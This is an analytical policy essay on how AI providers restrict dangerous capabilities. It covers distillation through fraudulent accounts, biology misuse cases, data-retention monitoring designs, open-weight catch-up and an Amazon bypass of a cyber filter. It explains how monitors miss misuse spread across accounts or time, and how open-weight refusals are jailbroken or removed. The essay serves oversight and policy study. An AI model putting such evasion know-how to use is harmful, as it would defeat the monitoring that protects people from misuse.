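Suppliers and contractors are another weak point. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group still had access at the time and had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating but has not publicly confirmed the access. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. If Bloomberg was right, outsiders reached the most tightly restricted model of its time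 on the day it was announced, without stealing the weights or getting past a filter.

### Accounts that stand for someone else

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but resellers hold large numbers of accounts under false names and sell access to people there. The provider then knows only the reseller's account. One such account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

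Sometimes users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as output from its own model, Kimi. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic had no contract with this customer, who didn't know that an American company was processing the footage.

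A group may also use most of its accounts for harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of armed drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. If a provider bans only the account with the weapons work, the team can still use the other eight.

### Distillation through false accounts

The largest known networks of false accounts belong to distillation campaigns, in which a company collects answers from another company's model to train its own. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. Distillation matters for dangerous capabilities because the distilled model runs without the safeguards on the original provider's servers. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even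 when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

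By September it had found campaigns by seven Chinese developers and published counts for five of them. The daily averages here assume that "May to July" means three full months:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
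| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is more than ten times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic has not said what period the February count covered.

Each account can send very few requests. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 5.6 a day per account. Many ordinary users send more than that, so a limit on each account's use would not have caught these accounts.

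Bans raise an attacker's costs, but perhaps not by much:

cost of accounts = c × N / n

Here N is the number of exchanges the attacker needs, n is the number each account provides before the provider bans it, and c is the cost of a new account. In the February campaigns, N was 16 million and n averaged about 670. If a false account cost $5, an invented figure, the three developers would have paid about $120,000 in total. If strict identity checks had raised the price to $100, they would have paid $2.4 million. But someone planning one serious crime may need only 100 exchanges. If the provider bans each account after 20, that person needs five accounts, which cost $25 at the lower price and $500 at the higher one. Stricter checks alone will therefore deter a distiller more than a dedicated criminal. To stop the criminal, the provider has to recognise that a new account belongs to someone it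 has already banned.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all at once. It also makes some users prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a blocked country. Earlier, in February, it tightened verification for security research programmes, student accounts and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Despite this, when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second pool ready.

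Filters worked better against Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but eventually gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which suggests that limiting access to a short list of approved users also helps.

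### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls that would hold them back, so evidence from other sources matters. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on the subject that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

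The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the American models each company had targeted. The advisory supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents is more clearly independent. Reuters concluded that Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on American output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Such documents are good evidence of distillation, but not necessarily of false accounts.

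China's commerce ministry had already responded to similar accusations on July 27, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and pointed to the very short interval between the release of American and Chinese models. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

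Anthropic's account weakens the point about timing. The company says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The ministry's objection about evidence is stronger, since Anthropic attributes the campaigns largely through account records that outsiders can't examine. But the ministry's reply defends distillation as a common practice and does not address the false identities. Whether distillation is fair competition or theft, a provider that can't keep out 24,000 false accounts will also struggle to keep out a few belonging to someone more dangerous.

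### Biologists with unclear purposes

Anthropic's September report also contains the most detailed public evidence of how people use a hosted model for potentially dangerous biological research. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

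The report describes five cases:

| Research | What the safeguards did | What the user obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked all the requests for help with the funding application | Later, help with editing research papers |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with analysis and planning |
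| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete funding application, drafted by Opus 5 in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Largely allowed it | Help with software and research |
| Redesign of several toxins | Largely allowed it | Help with design and progress reports |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The smallpox-related project was about weakening a virus, and the venom project aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants. Some details still worried the company. A military institute was to carry out the chikungunya work, although the application suggested the researchers were civilians. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

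Even questioning scientists might not reveal that their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have passed a passport check and given an honest but wrong account of their purpose. A provider therefore has to look at the institution as well as the applicant.

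*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the company's statement that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified. In biology, this was true mainly of the accounts, because Anthropic's filters let through most of the work in three of the five cases before it banned the users. It banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, so a scientist in a supported region could have made the same requests and kept the account.

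David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), found the report encouraging. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he stresses that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. But the disruption did not always last. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in blocked countries access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days. The platform also began using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

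Filters did limit how much Claude helped the researcher in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do biological research at an expert level. In the venom and toxin cases, a filter strict enough to stop the work would also have stopped the search for new drugs. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users, and that it needs stored data to see what those users do.

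### Why the records have to last

Under zero data retention, a filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider then discards the text. This works when one exchange is enough to reveal the harm. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, giving reporters an example of when it isn't. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. The filter can't connect the two because the provider has discarded the first conversation.

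A fraud described in Anthropic's report depended on the same limitation. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human, when Claude was playing thousands of invented people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Any one conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a willing user, so Anthropic saw the deception only when it looked at the whole operation.

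A provider could keep a running score for each account and delete the text of the requests. That would protect privacy better and catch patterns the provider already knows. But when the provider learned of a new method of attack, it could not search earlier requests for signs of that method. A reviewer would also have no text to use in clearing an honest user with a high score.

Thirty days of records can also be too short to identify an attacker. In the earlier example, ten related requests together gave a 37% chance that the user was an attacker. If the attacker sends one a week, a 30-day window never holds more than five, and the chance stays at about 0.24%, below the level of about 1% at which blocking became worthwhile. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping suspicious exchanges for longer, as Anthropic does, but it has to identify them as suspicious within the 30 days.

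### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect on June 9, 2026. It changed nothing for people on Claude's consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models, but they had to accept storage to use Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nobody at the company can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm. Customers can also hold the encryption keys and receive a record of each access.

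Many businesses still found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers generally understood the security argument but had obligations of their own. A business that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Law firms, banks and drug companies follow strict rules about who may read legal advice, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. If an Anthropic employee read such material to check a false alarm, the customer could breach those rules.

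The September threat report illustrates how much a provider can learn from its logs. Among the requests that DeepSeek had secretly forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and the strategic plans of a Chinese technology company. The logs that revealed misuse also contained the secrets of people who had never agreed to deal with Anthropic.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose real risks to its commercial success, especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models.

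Anthropic partly gave way on September 1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic announced a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable with zero data retention until the system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the monitoring it had called essential a few weeks before, though its filters still checked every exchange. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the new system entered public beta in late November.

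### Keeping the logs with the customer

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can store the record of its exchanges in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this record for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. They send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says none of its employees need to read the exchanges.

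Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Customers choose which parts to use. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to deal with the alerts. A large bank already has a team that watches for misconduct by its own employees, but a start-up with ten staff probably doesn't.

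OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that also looks for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays with the customer. OpenAI was developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets one that gives only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use its alert to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal may share the text.

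The arrangements differ mainly in what the provider learns:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud, if the customer chooses | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline |
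| Can the provider's staff read flagged text? | Yes, a few approved reviewers | Not required | Only if the customer shares it |

As an exception, OpenAI keeps and reviews images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. Its system is for business and API customers, so it doesn't change how OpenAI handles individual ChatGPT users' data.

### If the customer is the misuser

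Alerting the customer helps when the customer wants the misuse to stop. If a bank's employee is planning a fraud, or a thief has taken one of the bank's API keys, the bank has good reason to act. It may also investigate better than Anthropic could, because it knows which employees had a reason to run a given task.

If the company itself is behind the misuse, the alert goes to the culprit. It stops nothing, and it tells the company which activity the monitor noticed. The difference between customers is easy to estimate:

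share of misuse stopped = d × h × r

Here d is the chance that the monitor flags the misuse, h is the share of misuse that the customer would want to stop, and r is the chance that someone who wants to stop it acts on the alert. Suppose that d is 80% and r is 75%. A provider that received the alerts itself, and was just as likely to act on them, would stop 60% of the misuse. With alerts only to the customer, the results might be:

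| Customer | Misuse the customer would want to stop | Misuse stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A bank using the model internally | 95% | 57% |
| A reseller that profits from misuse | 10% | 6% |

Based on these invented numbers, Anthropic seems to lose little by trusting a bank and almost everything by trusting a dishonest reseller, so the result depends mostly on which companies it accepts. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on its own servers, so it can block a plainly dangerous request from any customer.

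OpenAI's limited alert works better against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can close the account. But it has to decide whether to close it without seeing the text. A label such as "cyberattack, high severity" could describe a crime or an authorised security test, and an honest customer may have to hand over confidential material to prove it was a test.

### If nobody can compare customers

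Separate logs also make it harder to notice misuse spread across several companies. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example has stolen keys from five companies and sends two of the ten requests through each. A monitor with access to only one company's two requests would estimate the chance of an attack at about 0.009%, far too low for an alert, instead of 37%. OpenAI's limited alerts don't solve this, because if the system flags nothing at any of the five companies, OpenAI receives nothing to compare.

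Comparison of this kind exposed the distillation campaigns. In Anthropic's example, a harmless-looking instruction to act as a data analyst became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says that effective detection has to connect activity across time and accounts. Its new system can do this for accounts within one company, but its September announcement doesn't describe comparison between companies. OpenAI cites attackers who coordinate across accounts as a reason for its system, but doesn't explain whether the system can match text from different customers.

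A provider can still compare information other than the text. Anthropic traced the February campaigns largely through network addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. A provider can use such records to find a network of thousands of accounts, but is less likely to find one person using five stolen keys that belong to different real companies, each with its own payment history.

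How much this matters depends on how many customers get the exemption. The old rules still apply to consumer accounts, where Anthropic can still compare everything, and to businesses that don't ask for the new system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the temporary arrangement to a company's own internal business applications. But the same page allows some products built on Claude to extend it to their own business customers, and Anthropic then depends on another company to know who the users are. After the bans in May, scientists on the platform in the chikungunya case continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

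## How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

A user blocked or banned by one provider can look for the same help from another model, as the platform in the chikungunya case did. A restriction therefore prevents harm only while the capability is hard to get elsewhere.

### Four ways for scarcity to end

A dangerous capability can spread by four routes, which differ in who gets it and what safeguards remain:

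| Route | Who gets the capability | Remaining safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model catches up | Anyone who can pay for the hardware | Refusal training, until someone removes it |
| A rival hosts a comparable model | The rival's customers | Whatever the rival applies |
| A competitor distils the restricted model | The competitor, then its users | Whatever the competitor applies |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief and anyone the thief shares them with | Refusal training, until someone removes it |

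The protected period ends with the earliest of these:

protected period = min(O, R, D, S) − P

P is the date when the provider first restricts the capability. O, R, D and S are the dates when it becomes available through an open-weight model, a rival host, a distilled copy and stolen weights, respectively, and "min" means the earliest of these dates. Suppose an open-weight model catches up five months after P. Even if the provider could protect its weights from theft for ten years, the restriction would keep the capability scarce for only five months, because most attackers could use the open model after that.

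How long a capability stays scarce also depends on the attacker. A state that steals the model's weights gets around the restriction, but it may keep the weights to itself, leaving ordinary criminals without the capability. Defenders may never learn of the theft.

The routes also affect each other, since distillation can help an open-weight developer catch up sooner. But a distiller can copy only the answers it gets, and Zhipu (Z.ai) gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because of the safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. That would make sense if the answers Moonshot collected contained few exploits.

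### Counting from April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Two Chinese developers have since offered models that can do some of the same work:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot releases Kimi K3 as a hosted model | July 16 | 100 |
| Moonshot's target for releasing Kimi K3's weights | July 27 | 111 |
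| GLM-5.3 is in use through an API | August 18 | 133 |
| Z.ai's target for releasing GLM-5.3's weights | About August 28 | 143 |

noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical article, gives the August 18 position. In both cases the hosted model arrived before the weights, so the rival host was the earlier route.

How long the protected period lasted depends on which capability Anthropic was protecting. If it was the ability to finish AISI's small practice network, which Mythos Preview had done in 3 of 10 attempts, the period lasted 100 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the same network once in 10 attempts. But when tested on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

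Sources disagree about when open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. If so, the capability stayed scarce for four to five months. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer lag. In its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry writes that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, before the release of Mythos Preview. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or early November.

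Open-weight developers could take even longer to catch up. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. If open-weight developers follow that trend without a similar jump, they would need another seven months and would catch up around May or June 2027.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most estimates use the same basic measure:

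lag = release date of the open-weight model − date when a closed model first reached the same score

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier differ mainly in which tests they use. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 lagged by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

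CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is from which tasks each model solves. On its scale, a lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). If one model has a 50% chance on a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released in December, in overall ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, in cyber ability.

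AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a group of simulated networks. These included the small network that Kimi K3 finished, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks, but on that network it matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few networks and because a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking skills.

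| Source and date | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

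A newer estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in overall ability on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber through most of 2025, so its own figures show the gap narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't clearly continue that trend, but it comes from different tests.

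The choice of tests can change the estimated lag a lot. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it no more than two months behind. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own programming test, which it kept private so that no model could have trained on the answers.

The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, had reached the level of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released the same month, scored 60. The lag applies only to the day an open-weight model comes out, and it can grow until the next one does. If the next one arrives three months later, a four-month lag may have grown to almost seven months.

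None of these estimates covers dangerous biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. CAISI's science tests provide only weak evidence. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, but nearly all leading models now score so high on this test that it can't reveal a lag. If open-weight models also trail by three to eight months in biology, then between December 2026 and May 2027 one could match the help that Anthropic described for Mythos 5.1. This is a guess, partly because a developer could filter the relevant knowledge out of its training data.

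Attackers also care about price. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 44 times for the price of one Opus attempt, which can make up for some lack of skill.

### What safeguards survive a release

Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. The company also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting access rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

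Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with a model's released weights. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to measure the effect of refusal training alone. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI considers these results a lower bound on the danger, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

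Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but Epoch AI got a similar result. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on the Firefox browser and never triggered a safeguard from any provider, including Z.ai. Companies that host an open-weight model could add filters, but users can choose a host that doesn't.

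The loss is also permanent, since a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, as AISI points out.

### The adaptation buffer

Restricting a capability that will spread within months may still be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urged such preparation because controlling who develops and uses AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

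In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner adds a reason to expect the spread. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few huge computing centres. But to stop terrorists from getting help with a known pathogen, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which ever cheaper machines can reach. Toner writes that the hardware needed for a given ability often drops from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the time at a year or less.

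Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on the spread of dangerous AI would similarly become more invasive and less effective each year.

She therefore proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what is coming. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying wide availability, for instance by keeping the newest models private, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that preparations start sooner. To prepare for cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators change their security practices, building the best models into defensive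 tools, and planning for recovery after a major attack.

Toner doesn't promise this will work. AI may advance so fast that the buffer is too short, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument supports server-side restrictions as a way to gain time, as long as other people use that time.

### What defenders did with the time

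Some defenders moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published by Mozilla, attributes the increase partly to the new model and partly to big improvements in how Mozilla's engineers used AI models. Partners across Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws, but Chauvin and colleagues caution that spending on the search also rose sharply, so the totals don't show how much the model itself contributed.

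Repairs were slower. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that the company had told maintainers about roughly 530 of them and that only 75 had patches by May 22. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Those 75 patches came within 45 days of the April announcement. At that pace, maintainers would need more than ten months to repair all 530 flaws, about twice as long as GLM-5.3 took to appear. The pace may have improved, since Anthropic reported many of the flaws only partway through the 45 days. But the figures suggest that there were too few people to check and install repairs, a shortage that better access to models only partly solves.

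Publishing a fix can also help attackers. In the Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It used them to develop working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to expose a user's files. The total cost, including preparation, was more than $100,000. A similar effort against Chrome failed. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 developed its fastest attack in 12 hours.

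### Whether the delay falls on the wrong people

Critics of restriction think attackers lose much less than defenders do. In June, after the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 100 security professionals complained in an open letter that this had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Stan 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Because the suspension cut off even approved users, the letter is weaker evidence against restrictions that let verified defenders through.

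Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals benefit most from a model they can run privately and without monitoring, even if it is less capable. They could use it throughout an operation, and most aren't held back by any single difficult task. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep strong offensive capabilities from malicious users. Attackers have started to use open models. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

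So far, though, there is little sign that attackers were waiting for a model like Mythos. By mid-September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026). His best guess was that old, unrepaired flaws still worked well enough for criminals. If he is right, restricting the discovery of new flaws has little effect on most of today's attacks, but it may matter more once defenders have fixed the old ones.

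Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, drew a stronger conclusion from the lack of visible harm. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of serious flaws in popular software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

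His original argument has another weakness. Defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to repair flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, so a quiet September might mean that the danger was small or that the delay had worked. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what would have happened in 2026 without the delay.

### Why months help less in biology

In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can give lasting protection, because flaws repaired in that time stay repaired. The next hosted model may find more flaws, but its provider can again give defenders a head start, so a series of short delays can be useful.

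A five-month delay does little to protect devices that won't be updated for years. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* warns that industrial controls, security cameras and building systems get few patches, and that their owners often don't know everything they have connected.

Much of biological defence resembles those devices. Toner's suggested defences include a universal flu vaccine, drugs that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Governments can buy masks within months, but new vaccines and drugs usually need years of research and trials. If a vaccine programme needs five years, a five-month delay covers only a twelfth of it, and the vaccine gives no protection until it is finished. Stricter screening of DNA orders is one of the few measures that could take effect within a typical open-weight lag.

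The buffer may also have started earlier in biology. Toner thought people could already foresee models that help novices make known pathogens, and that preparations should begin at once. If so, waiting for a model to demonstrate the capability would reduce the time left to prepare.

Delaying access to a dangerous biological capability prevents any attacks that would have happened during the delay, and preventing an outbreak might be worth a great deal. But once people can run a capable model on private hardware, nobody can detect its misuse for chemical or biological harm, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes. The capability may therefore need to stay scarce for years while biological defences are developed, and one company can't ensure that if another developer releases the weights of a comparable model.

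## Who decides what is blocked and when a bypass is serious

A provider that restricts its own model also decides what counts as dangerous, how much to block, and whether a bypass needs urgent action. Governments, competitors and users may disagree. In June 2026, one such disagreement took Anthropic's two strongest models offline for more than two weeks.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the US government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

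Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. The safeguards relied on a filter to distinguish searches for security flaws from ordinary help with code, and the researchers found a case where it couldn't. According to Stan, they used open-source code that contained both known flaws and deliberately planted ones. Fable identified several flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

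Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass, but accounts differ on how the government found out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a June 11 call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

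Amazon's public statement fits either version. The company said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday and Friday. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that it matters who started the conversation. A company's warning against its own investment is more convincing if the company volunteered it than if it was answering officials who may have been looking for a reason to act.

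### The deadline on June 12

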